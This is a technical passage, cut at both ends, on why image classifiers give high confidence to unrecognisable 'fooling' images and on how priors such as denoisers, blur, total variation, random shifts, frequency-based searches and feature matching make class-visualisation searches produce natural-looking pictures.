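They also multiplied random noise images by α until a normally trained network reached 99.9 per cent confidence, then projected the scaled images back into the cube of valid pixel values. The median α was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. After projection, between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the images still received more than 95 per cent confidence. At a scale of 8.1, nearly nine-tenths of the values end up at full brightness, so a typical CIFAR-10 result is a mostly white picture with darker specks. High confidence is therefore also common at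 the edge of the cube, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Confidence usually falls when nobody is searching

In contrast to these results, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks more often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. As inputs moved further from the training data, the outputs tended towards the best prediction that a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this means the frequencies of the classes in the training set. The pattern held across eight datasets, including in a test where a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes was shown sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects.

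Kang and colleagues trace this to a signal that shrinks from layer to layer, because unfamiliar inputs align less well with the network's weights. The output then depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the image, and these approximate the class frequencies.

Adversarial examples did not follow this pattern. When Kang and colleagues changed MNIST digits along the sign of the gradient, the internal signals became larger than those of the original digits, and the predictions moved away from the class frequencies. The researchers suggest that the optimisation aligns the input with the weights. In the linear model, alignment also accounts for the difference between a shift of 15 and one of 0.04.

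Hein and colleagues measured how much a search inside the cube can raise a classifier's confidence. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9 per cent on test images and 82.5 per cent on smoothed noise. On MNIST, the figures were 99.1 and 46.3 per cent. They then searched around each noise image for a more confident one, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3. The average confidence rose to 100.0 per cent on all four datasets. Moderate confidence on random noise is therefore no evidence that a classifier will resist images generated by following its gradient.

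Kang and colleagues found another exception in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding noise made it predict higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise supplied a feature that the network associates with age, even though it made the face less like a real one.

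### Telling classes apart without the whole object

As Nguyen and colleagues noted, the evolved images also contain features that distinguish a class, without the rest of the object. The softmax formula shows why those features can be enough for high confidence. The logarithm of the confidence in class c is z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j), so a feature that raises every logit equally has no effect, while one found mainly in class c raises the confidence a lot. If red stitching on white is rare outside baseballs, the network can learn to rely on the stitching and make little use of the ball's round shape. One would then expect a search for high-confidence images to find something like the evolved "baseball", which has stitching but no ball.

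Removing repeated parts has only a small effect, which fits this explanation because a network that sums local evidence may need only a few copies to be confident. Repetition is not just a side effect of CPPNs. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the images Simonyan's group made by gradient ascent also contained repeated features, such as fox ears.

The similar images for related classes, such as the three lizards, are harder to interpret. On MNIST, the patterns for 3 and 8 also often resembled each other. Shared features could explain the resemblance, but some of it arises because MAP-Elites reuses one class's image for another. However, the resemblance recurred in separate runs, which suggests that the classifier also groups these classes together. A shared pattern alone cannot make the classifier score one lizard class above the other two, so smaller differences between the images must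 account for the higher score.

The transfer of many CPPN images between networks also partly fits this explanation. Of the images that two ImageNet networks gave the same label, 96.6 per cent received a higher confidence from the network they had evolved against. The images thus seem to combine features that both networks use with details specific to one of them.

This explanation works well for pictures with stitching or buttons and less well for static. SPOOF's scattered dots on a black canvas contain nothing a person would call a feature of the class. The network may be responding to patterns that people don't notice, or many small contributions from the dots may add up, as in the linear model. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart, because a feature detector in a network is itself a weighted sum followed by a simple function.

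### What remains unexplained

Kang and colleagues cannot yet say whether an unfamiliar input will raise or lower a network's confidence. In their face experiment, blur and noise both moved the pictures away from the training data but had opposite effects on the predictions.

It is also unclear why ViT-B/16 was easier to fool than ResNet-50. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, direct coding with 8,000 queries per class reached a median confidence of 95.08 per cent on ViT-B/16 and 28.67 per cent on ResNet-50. They suggest that the transformer assigns high confidence to many noise-like images, but this describes the result without giving a cause.

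If anything, the ReLU theorem would suggest the reverse order. It applies to ResNet-50, which uses ReLU units, but probably not to ViT-B/16, which uses layer normalisation to rescale the numbers computed for each input to a standard size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded however far away the input is, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, does not guarantee this bound because it takes its scale from the training data. But bounded logits can still be large enough to give a fooling image high confidence. If the other 999 classes have equal logits, a lead of about 12.4 over them is enough for 99.6 per cent confidence.

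Region size doesn't clearly explain the difference between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 either. Fort and colleagues found larger regions in better classifiers, which is consistent with ViT-B/16 being the more accurate of the two. But AlexNet is less accurate than both, and with 50,000 queries per class direct coding fooled it more thoroughly than ResNet-50. Gupta and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each architecture, so the cause could be the training procedure rather than the transformer design. Training several copies of both architectures in the same way and repeating the searches would help separate these possible causes.

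## Adding a model of natural images to the search

A search that follows only the classifier uses p(y|x), which can be close to 1 where p(x) is almost zero. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues derive an update rule that uses both p(y|x) and p(x). The rule has three terms, and setting the weights of two of them to zero gives the plain gradient ascent that produces fooling images.

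### From Bayes' rule to an update rule

Someone who wants a picture of class c wants a draw from p(x | y = c), the distribution of images within that class. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y = c) = p(x) p(y = c | x) / p(y = c)

The denominator is the overall frequency of the class, which is the same for every image. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient with respect to the image (written ∇) then removes the denominator:

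∇ log p(x | y = c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y = c | x)

The first term on the right is the score of natural images, which points towards more plausible images. Backpropagation through the classifier gives the second term. Only the second term depends on the class, so one model of natural images can serve every class. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price, 2025) uses the same sum for tasks such as sharpening a blurred picture, with a noisy measurement in place of the class label.

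Langevin dynamics is a standard way of drawing samples from a distribution using only its score. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error*, give its simplest form as

x_(t+1) = x_t + η ∇ log p(x_t) + √(2η) z_t

where η is a small step size and z_t is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The score pulls the point towards higher density and the noise keeps it moving. With small enough steps and a long enough run, the point visits each region in proportion to its probability.

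Nguyen and colleagues apply this rule to p(x | y = c) and give each part its own weight:

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε1 ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + ε2 ∂log p(y = c | x_t)/∂x_t + N(0, ε3²)

The ε1 term moves the image towards one that looks more natural, whatever its class. The ε2 term raises the classifier's confidence in class c. The last term adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε3, so different runs produce different images. Standard Langevin dynamics requires ε1 = ε2 = η and ε3² = 2η.

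Plain gradient ascent on the log confidence has the weights (ε1, ε2, ε3) = (0, 1, 0). Nguyen and colleagues point out that it can also be read as a search with a positive ε1 and a flat p(x), since a model in which all images are equally plausible has a gradient of zero. Leaving out the prior therefore means assuming that static is as plausible as a photograph. Adding noise alone would not fix this, because with a flat prior the sampler would visit images in proportion to the classifier's confidence in them, and most of the images in a high-confidence region are probably unrecognisable.

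### The search in one dimension

The effect of each term is easy to calculate if an "image" is a single number x. Suppose there are two equally likely classes, both Gaussian with a variance of 1, one with mean +1 and the other with mean −1. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, analyse the same pair of classes. For the class with mean +1, a perfect classifier computes

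p(y = +1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

and the two gradients are

- class gradient: 1 − tanh x
- score of p(x): tanh x − x

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

At x = 10, the classifier's confidence in the class with mean +1 is within about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of 1, yet fewer than one draw in 10¹⁹ from these classes would be 10 or more. This is a one-dimensional fooling image. The classifier's answer is still correct, because if a value of 10 came from either class, it almost certainly came from the one with mean +1.

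The class gradient is positive everywhere, so a search that follows it alone moves to the right for ever. It slows down as the confidence approaches 1 but never stops or turns back. Adding the prior with equal weight makes the total gradient

(tanh x − x) + (1 − tanh x) = 1 − x

which is zero at x = 1. The noiseless search now settles at the mean of the class from any starting point (if the steps are small). With the prior alone, it would settle at 0, halfway between the two classes.

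The prior outweighs the class term at large x because a log confidence can never rise above zero. Moving from x = 1 to x = 10 raises the log confidence by only 0.13 and lowers log p(x) by 40.6. Similarly, with a classifier of 1,000 classes, an image with a confidence of 0.1 per cent can gain at most log 1000, or about 6.9. At equal weights, the class term therefore can't make up for a larger loss in log p(x). At a class weight of 100, it can make up for a loss of up to 691.

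### The cost of separate weights

Nguyen and colleagues leave out one step of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, the textbook algorithm behind their update. After each move, the full algorithm compares the probability of the new point with that of the old one, corrects for the direction of the pull, and sometimes rejects the move. Nguyen and colleagues accept every move because this step requires the value of p(x), at least up to a constant factor, and their image models provide only its gradient. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, also accept every move and assume that the error is negligible for small steps.

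In the one-dimensional example with equal weights and matching noise, the samples have the correct mean of 1, but their variance is exactly 1/(1 − η/2) instead of 1, where η is the step size. A step size of 0.1 makes the variance about 5 per cent too large, and a step size of 1 doubles it. At 2 or above, the chain does not converge.

The rejection step can also be approximated without knowing p(x). In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) add up the estimated score along a path from the old point to the new one, which gives the difference in log p(x) between them. They tried this on artificial ten-dimensional data and obtained samples that closely resembled the original data. However, the method requires extra evaluations of the score for every move and depends on the score being accurate along the whole path.

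Tuning the three weights separately changes the distribution that the search samples from. For small steps and exact gradients, it becomes proportional to

p(x)^a p(y = c | x)^b, with a = 2ε1/ε3² and b = 2ε2/ε3²

Only a = b = 1 gives the true distribution of the class. Reducing the noise raises both exponents together, which concentrates the samples around the most probable images. In physics, this is called lowering the temperature. Raising ε2 alone favours images that the classifier labels with especially high confidence.

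The table shows the effect of the class weight in the one-dimensional example, with a = 1 throughout. The second and third columns describe the point where a search without noise settles, given the same ratio of weights, and the last column describes samples drawn with noise.

| Class weight b | Settles at | Confidence there (%) | Standard deviation of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 88.1 | 1.00 |
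| 10 | 1.65 | 96.4 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 2.45 | 99.3 | 0.54 |

A weight of 100 raises the confidence above 99 per cent, but it nearly halves the spread and moves the search away from the centre of the class. The point 2.45 is still fairly ordinary, since about 7 per cent of the class lies further to the right. At a weight of 100,000, the search would settle near 5.37, more than four standard deviations from the class mean.

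Nguyen and colleagues chose separate weights because in their experiments these gave a better balance between image quality and diversity. They also argue on theoretical grounds that training on random batches of data adds its own noise, which breaks the link between step size and noise. This argument seems less convincing than the experimental result, because the search runs through fixed networks and the gradients at a given image involve no random batches.

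Guidance in diffusion models (generators that turn noise into an image through many small denoising steps) is usually meant to sample from the density with a = 1 and a class weight above 1. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that it does not sample from this density, and *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) lists other analyses that agree.

### Logit, softmax or log-softmax

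Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns p(y = c | x) into log p(y = c | x), so the correct class gradient is the gradient of the logarithm of the softmax output. Simonyan's group and others had used the gradient of the logit because it gave better pictures than the gradient of the softmax output. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the softmax output performed badly because its gradient vanishes when confidence is low, rather than because it takes the other classes into account. Using the logarithm avoids the vanishing gradient and still takes the other classes into account.

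The three gradients can be compared in the one-dimensional example by giving the classes the logits x and −x, which reproduce the correct confidences.

| Quantity to increase | Gradient at x = −5 | Gradient at x = 0 | Gradient at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax output | 0.00009 | 0.5 | 0.0049 |
| Log of softmax output | 2.0 | 1 | 0.0049 |

At x = −5, the classifier is almost certain of the wrong class. The log-softmax gradient is at its largest there, while the softmax gradient is almost zero. At x = 3, the classifier is already confident and both gradients are small, but the logit's gradient is unchanged. Without a prior and with a step size of 1, a search on the logit gets from x = 0 to x = 10 in ten steps, while a search on the log-softmax takes more than 100 million.

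Without a prior, using the softmax output instead of its logarithm changes only the length of the steps, but with a prior it also changes the balance between the classifier term and the prior term. At a confidence of 0.001, the softmax gradient is a thousandth of the log gradient that the derivation requires, so the prior could pull the image towards another class before the classifier has much influence.

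Searching on the logit causes a different error. With the prior at equal weight, the search settles at 1.96 instead of 1. If the classifier used the logits 2x and 0, which give exactly the same confidences, the search would settle at about 3. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary feature of how the network represents its probabilities. Searches on logits can still produce good pictures, but they do not sample from p(x | y = c), and a prior weight that suits one classifier may not suit another.

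### Sampling and maximising

With ε3 = 0, the update moves toward the most probable image, or at least a local peak in probability. With the right amount of noise, it draws samples instead. In the one-dimensional example, maximising always returns 1, while sampling returns values spread around 1 with a standard deviation of 1.

Even with correct sampling, about 16 per cent of the samples fall below 0, where the classifier prefers the other class. The two classes overlap, and genuine members of the class fall below 0 equally often, so these samples are not errors. But someone who wants an image that the classifier accepts would have to discard them or raise the class weight. With a class weight of 10, well under 0.1 per cent of the samples fall below 0.

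Maximising a probability density in many dimensions can give a point unlike any typical sample, even though in one dimension values near the peak are common. If each of the 150,528 colour values in an image varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image would be the mean, but nearly every sample would lie about 388 (the square root of 150,528) away from it and would not look like it. Real images are not distributed like this, but the models of p(x) described earlier also assign their highest densities to unusually plain pictures. A search that fully maximises p(x) p(y|x) may therefore produce a plain, simplified example of the class.

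Maximising also limits variety. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the results of searches without added noise differ only because of their starting points, and tend to end at one or a few peaks. This may not matter for a single picture of a lion, but it does if the pictures are meant to show the range of lions that a classifier accepts.

However, noise does not guarantee varied samples in a run of practical length. Song and Ermon ran Langevin dynamics on two well-separated clusters of points in the plane, one containing a fifth of the probability and the other four-fifths. Even with exact scores, the samples fell into the clusters in the wrong proportions. The score inside each cluster barely depends on that cluster's share of the probability, so only rare crossings between the clusters could correct the proportions. A chain can therefore be slow to mix, or move between different kinds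 of image, even when the score is accurate.

### Getting the score from a denoiser

The classifier's gradient is easy to compute, but no formula exists for the score of natural images. A denoising autoencoder (DAE) can estimate it. To train one, a researcher adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each training image and adjusts the network so that its output R, given the noisy copy, is as close as possible to the original in squared error. The score is then approximately

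∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

The reason is that many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The output with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. If plausible images are more common on one side of x, the average lies on that side, and R(x) − x points toward it.

The calculation is short. Let q(x) be the density of noisy images, which is the clean density blurred by the noise, and let u stand for a clean image:

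q(x) = ∫ p(u) N(x; u, σ²) du

Here N(x; u, σ²) is the probability density of getting x by adding noise to u. Its gradient with respect to x is the same density multiplied by (u − x)/σ². Differentiating q and dividing by q therefore gives

∇ log q(x) = (average of u given x − x) / σ² = (R(x) − x) / σ²

for a perfect denoiser. This is exact for any σ, but the score it gives is that of the noisy images. Vincent had established the link between denoising and the score of the blurred density in 2011, for autoencoders of a particular form. Alain and Bengio proved that the estimate approaches the score of the clean density as σ shrinks to zero, whatever the form of the network, provided that it has enough capacity and training data.

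A standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, provides a check. With σ = 0.5, the noisy values have a variance of 1.25, and the best denoiser multiplies its input by 1/1.25 = 0.8. At x = 2 it returns R(2) = 1.6, so the estimate is

(1.6 − 2) / 0.25 = −1.6

This equals the score of the noisy density, −2/1.25, while the score of the clean density is −2. With σ = 0.1, the estimate would be −1.98.

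The discrepancy has only a small effect in the two-class example. If the prior term comes from a perfect denoiser with σ = 0.5 and the class term from the original classifier, the noiseless search settles at about 0.965 instead of 1. Some blurring may even be necessary, because if natural images lie on a thin surface in image space, the clean density has no well-defined score away from that surface. When Song and Ermon trained a network to estimate the score of clean CIFAR-10 images, its training loss fluctuated irregularly. The loss converged once they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which people can hardly see.

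With a denoiser as the prior, the whole search is

```
x ← starting image
repeat:
    r ← R(x) − x                            (denoiser)
    g ← gradient of log p(y = c | x)        (classifier)
    x ← x + ε1 · r + ε2 · g + noise of s.d. ε3
```

Here ε1 includes the division by σ², so published weights are easy to misread. For a search of this kind directly in pixel space, the supplementary materials for *Plug & Play Generative Networks* give the weights (1, 100,000, 25.6) and a denoiser with σ = 25.6. The class gradient's weight is about 153 times that of the prior's gradient, rather than 100,000 times, because R(x) − x is already σ² ≈ 655 times the score.

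A denoiser also differs from a true density model in that its output need not be the gradient of any function. Alain and Bengio show that the output of a simple DAE is usually not a gradient unless its encoder and decoder share weights. But they got better results without shared weights, and advise against worrying much about the exact form. When the output is not a gradient, the formula for the density p(x)^a p(y = c | x)^b is only approximate.

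### Where the estimated score fails

A denoiser is trained only on noisy copies of its training images, so its output is unreliable for inputs unlike any of these copies. A search may well start from such an input, such as uniform random static. For a 224 × 224 image with colour values between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.1 places the copies at a distance of about 39 from their originals, while static typically lies at least 112 from any photograph. R(x) − x therefore might not lead from static to a natural image.

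According to *Generative Models* (2026), accuracy is poor in such low-density regions because the training loss gives them little weight and few training samples fall there. In Song and Ermon's two-cluster example, the learned score matched the true one only close to the cluster centres.

A poor estimate can slow the search and also create false peaks where there are no data. Alain and Bengio trained denoisers on points along a spiral, and in some cases the arrows R(x) − x led back to the spiral from nearby but to false peaks from further away. A small σ makes this more likely because the denoiser is trained on almost no points away from the data. A large σ covers more of the space but blurs away detail.

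*Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (Bengio, Yao and colleagues, 2013) reports the same false peaks in high-dimensional problems and proposes a remedy called walkback. During training, walkback runs the model's own sampling steps starting from a training image, then trains the model to return to that image from the points it reached. On MNIST digits, this raised a conservative estimate of the test images' log-likelihood from −142 to −116, and fewer of the samples looked spurious.

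Cao and colleagues prove that the problem can be severe. Their target is a d-dimensional Gaussian centred 7√d from the origin, and the search starts near the origin. They construct an estimated score that is correct at distances beyond 5√d but pulls towards the origin within 4√d. Samples from the target almost never fall in the inner region, so the average error over them shrinks exponentially as d grows, and testing the denoiser on typical images would not reveal the error. The search nevertheless stays trapped near the origin for a time that grows exponentially with d.

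They designed this worst case to fail, and a trained network need not behave so badly. Cao and colleagues prove that starting the search from real data as a precaution can also fail, if the estimated score has memorised those samples. They recommend starting from samples that were not used to train the score.

The class term can also carry a search away from the region where the prior is accurate. Xun and colleagues demonstrate this with a standard Gaussian prior and a noisy measurement. They start from perfect samples of the prior and follow the exact combined gradient with noise. Averaged over possible measurements, the variance of the samples falls from 1 to about 0.55 before it recovers. This is harmless in one dimension, but in many dimensions it moves nearly all the samples into a region where the prior almost never produces samples. An estimated score may be badly wrong there even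 if its average error is tiny. A classifier's gradient could plausibly have the same effect, especially with a large ε2.

Song and Ermon address this by training one network on many noise levels. The search starts with the score for heavy noise, which is reliable over a much larger region, and reduces the noise level as the image approaches the data. Diffusion models use the same approach.

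## Priors designed by hand

A denoiser learns the score of natural images from data. A researcher can instead write down a penalty R(x) that is small for plausible images and use −R(x) as log p(x), up to a constant. Without added noise, the three-weight update becomes

x_(t+1) = x_t − ε1 ∂R(x_t)/∂x_t + ε2 ∂log p(y = c | x_t)/∂x_t

A prior designed by hand needs no training and adds little to the running time, most of which is spent computing the classifier's gradient. But a short formula captures only a few regularities of photographs, so it doesn't rule out fooling images that share them.

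### L2 decay

The simplest penalty is the squared length of the image, ‖x‖², after subtracting the average training image. Simonyan and colleagues started from an all-zero image, maximised the class logit minus this penalty, and added the training average back at the end. The penalty's gradient is proportional to x, so each step shrinks the image slightly towards the average:

x_(t+1) = (1 − λ) x_t + ε2 ∂log p(y = c | x_t)/∂x_t

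In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a Gaussian prior centred on the average image. If every colour value has variance s², the score is −x/s² and λ = ε1/s².

L2 decay rules out extreme colours but ignores how the pixels are arranged. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph produces static with exactly the same L2 norm, so both are equally probable under the prior. If the logit were a linear function w·x, a search on it would converge to (ε2/λ)w, a picture of the weights, however noisy they are.

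In their 2014 replication of Simonyan's work, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the image by 0.99 at each step, and AlexNet's average confidence was still 98.59 per cent. This decay produced recognisable parts but not whole, coherent objects.

### Blur and total variation

Static changes sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas most neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar. One way to use this difference is to blur the image at every step:

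x_(t+1) = blur(x_t) + ε2 ∂log p(y = c | x_t)/∂x_t

A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves 29 per cent of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels and 98 per cent in stripes that repeat every 32 pixels. When the blur is repeated over many steps, the fine stripes disappear unless the classifier's gradient keeps restoring them.

Nguyen and colleagues combined a slight blur with weaker decay and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. In another run, they gave the prior more weight by using smaller gradient steps and a slightly stronger blur. Some pictures became clearer, but the images for many classes never reached 99 per cent confidence.

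Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels directly:

R(x) = Σ_(i,j) [ (x_(i,j+1) − x_(i,j))² + (x_(i+1,j) − x_(i,j))² ]^(β/2)

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) used a total variation penalty to reconstruct photographs from a network's internal activations. The penalty's exponent, β, controls how strongly it favors gradual changes in brightness over sharp edges. Suppose the brightness along a row rises from 0 to 1, either in one jump or in ten equal steps. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 in both cases, so sharp edges survive, but the reconstructions contained isolated spikes. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the gradual rise. This removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

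*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, a later paper by Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), also applied the penalty to activation maximization, with β = 2. It replaced L2 decay with a penalty on the sixth power of each pixel's value. Doubling a pixel's value then multiplies its penalty by 64 instead of 4, so colours can vary freely within the normal range but rarely leave it.

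Thirteen volunteers compared pairs of reconstructions made with no regularisation, a little or a lot, and chose the easier one to understand in each pair. Some regularisation was always better than none, and the deepest layers needed a lot of it. But each reconstruction was made by searching for an image that matched the activations of a real photograph, which contain much more information than a class label.

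The main weakness of both blur and total variation is that they weaken edges along with the noise, because edges are high-frequency detail too. Neither method constrains the picture as a whole. For example, a penalty on neighbouring pixels does not control how many peppers appear, and the 2019 survey shows "bell pepper" images with several pieces of pepper scattered across the canvas.

### Random shifts

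Random shifting, or jitter, moves the image by a few pixels before each gradient calculation. Writing τ_t for the shift at step t, the rule is

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε2 ∂log p(y = c | τ_t(x_t))/∂x_t

On average, randomly shifting the image at each step raises the log confidence over all the shifts, so a pattern that works only at one exact position gains little. For a linear score, the average gradient is the mean of shifted copies of the weights. Averaging over shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels cancels stripes that repeat every 4 pixels but barely affects broad shapes. This blurs the gradient rather than the image, so edges can still build up if the gradient consistently reinforces them. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that shifting produced larger, crisper structures in AlexNet's "tree frog" image.

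A fox's ear raises the score almost anywhere in the picture, so shifting doesn't prevent repeated parts. It can even encourage them, because new fragments may start wherever the shifted window falls. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* reduces this by restricting the later steps to the centre of the canvas, which concentrates the search on one object. Ten final steps with shifts over the whole canvas then sharpen the edges. The resulting images had far fewer duplicated fragments, but the schedule has five phases, each with its own settings.

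### Searching over frequencies

The search can also change a different set of numbers from the pixels. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In a method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017, the search changes a list of wave coefficients z, and the program draws the image as

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and w gives low frequencies larger weights. The weight enters twice, once in the gradient with respect to z and once in drawing the image. A wave with a tenth of the weight therefore grows a hundred times more slowly than it would with full weight.

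This method slows the growth of high frequencies but does not prevent it. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, report that the method fails on modern deep networks no matter how many shifts, rotations and other transformations one adds. They used it to make ten images per ImageNet class with a vision transformer, and the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem.

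Their own method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and changes only the phases φ:

φ_(t+1) = φ_t + ε ∂a(x_t)/∂φ_t, where x_t = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ_t))

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes and a is the activation to maximise. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes guarantees a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, but it allows any arrangement of phases, including one that looks like cloudy static.

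### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build an image from components of many sizes, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224:

x = 1/2 + 1/2 tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

P_r is a colour image r pixels wide and high, which the program enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. The tanh keeps the colour values between 0 and 1. The target is the CLIP embedding of a text prompt, and the search raises the cosine similarity between that embedding and the image's:

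```
P_1, ..., P_224 ← starting values
repeat 100 times:
    x ← 1/2 + 1/2 tanh(sum of all P_r, enlarged to full size)
    make 32 copies of x, each with a random shift and added noise
    g ← gradient of their similarity to the prompt, over three CLIP models
    move every P_r along its part of g
```

The shifts can be up to 56 pixels in each direction, so the program draws on a 336 × 336 canvas and keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels at the end.

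In the simplest case, enlarging copies each coarse pixel over the block it covers. On a 224 × 224 canvas, the single pixel of P_1 covers 50,176 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. If brightening every pixel would raise the score, P_1 moves 50,176 times as far as a number in P_224. If the gradient is a fine checkerboard, it cancels out in both P_1 and P_112, where each number covers a 2 × 2 block. Broad changes therefore happen much faster than fine ones. But P_224 alone can draw practically any image, so the formula doesn't exclude any fooling images. It only makes some of them slow to reach, which is probably why stopping after 100 steps matters.

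Fort and Whitaker's evidence of quality is mostly example pictures. They show images for 18 varied prompts, four runs each for a volcanic eruption and a winter night in Cambridge, reconstructions of photographs from their embeddings, and national flags that are recognisable but "far from perfect". They report no human ratings and no test with an independent classifier, so the method's success rate is unknown.

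They also show that the power spectrum of a generated image falls as 1/f², as in natural photographs, so doubling the frequency f cuts the power to a quarter. This rules out ordinary static but is weak evidence that the picture is recognisable, because scrambling the phases of a photograph makes it unrecognisable without changing its power spectrum.

Fort and Whitaker conclude that classifiers and encoders already contain the knowledge needed to generate images. If so, a separately trained image model might be unnecessary. Alternatively, the several CLIP models and the random shifts may be acting as a prior. Their comparison of three versions of the method helps separate these explanations. Plain pixel search produced adversarial patterns, and using several models with shifts and noise produced some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the components produced a natural-looking picture.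 They also report that a single CLIP model is enough, but that neither the components nor the shifts and noise are enough alone.

The ensemble is therefore not the main cause. Similarly, averaging three ImageNet classifiers did not prevent fooling in the earlier evolutionary experiment. The shifts probably matter more, since most of the nearly blank images that matched CLIP's targets stopped matching after a slight crop. On this evidence, some prior is necessary, though it does not always have to be learned. Here, the components and the random changes together provide it.

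Fort and Whitaker also add corrective prompts by hand. They give "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight to stop the search from writing the prompt's words into the picture, and do the same with "multiple exposure" to prevent overlaid scenes. The method worked badly with some CLIP models for no obvious reason. It may also work less well with a classifier trained only on class labels, because CLIP learned from captions, which can describe a whole scene.

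### Matching the features of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) runs 50 photographs of the class through the classifier and records the activations in several layers. It then changes the generated image until its own activations have a similar distribution, without using the class score.

For each channel (one feature detector applied all over the image), the program sorts the activations by size and compares them with the average sorted list from the photographs. Writing z_(i) for the i-th smallest of the image's n activations and z̄_(i) for the photographs' average, the penalty for one channel is

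(1/n) Σ_i ( z_(i) − z̄_(i) )²

and each step moves the image down the gradient of the total over all channels and layers, plus small total-variation and L2 terms.

Suppose an ear detector covers four positions, and the photographs give the sorted list 0, 0, 1, 5, with a strong response in one place. An image with three ears might give 0, 5, 5, 5, for a penalty of 10.25. The penalty therefore discourages repeated parts, which none of the simpler penalties does. However, sorting discards position, so the one remaining ear could be anywhere, and deeper layers restrict the layout only indirectly.

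Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three images per ImageNet class, then checked the images with the classifier that had guided the search and with CLIP, which had played no part in it. The table gives the share of images that each model assigned to the intended class, for searches on ResNet-50 and on ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer. DeepInversion, which raises the class logit while matching feature statistics, does not work on transformers.

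| Method | ResNet-50 images: ResNet-50 (%) | ResNet-50 images: CLIP (%) | ViT-L/32 images: ViT-L/32 (%) | ViT-L/32 images: CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted frequencies | 21.3 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 65.8 |

ResNet-50 assigned every DeepInversion image to the intended class, but CLIP did so for fewer than a third of them, so many may be fooling images or close to it. CLIP recognised VITAL's ResNet-50 images almost as often as photographs. MACO did badly even though its images have a natural spectrum, and ResNet-50 itself usually assigned them to the wrong class. For example, it classified an image MACO generated for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place.

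Fifty-eight volunteers also judged the images. In the hardest task, they described a picture without knowing its class, and a text encoder compared their answers with the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods. The differences were much smaller in a second study, in which 42 people answered multiple-choice questions about images of four classes. They were right every time for VITAL and DeepInversion, 93 per cent of the time for MACO and 90 per cent for weighted frequencies. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate how easily people would recognise a method's images unaided.

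VITAL depends heavily on its photographs. With five per class instead of 50, CLIP's accuracy on the ResNet-50 images fell from 66.6 to 57.6 per cent, and adding 20 pictures from outside the class lowered it to 47.3 per cent. Even with good photographs, the layout of the generated images is often wrong, as with ambulances and vacuum cleaners.

### Choosing a method

The times in the table come from different hardware and are only a rough guide.

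| Method | Real images the search needs | Cost per image | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 decay | Training average | One gradient per step | Noise, scattered parts |
| Blur, total variation | None | Slightly more than L2 decay | Soft edges, repeated parts |
| Random shifts | None | One gradient per shifted copy | Repeated parts |
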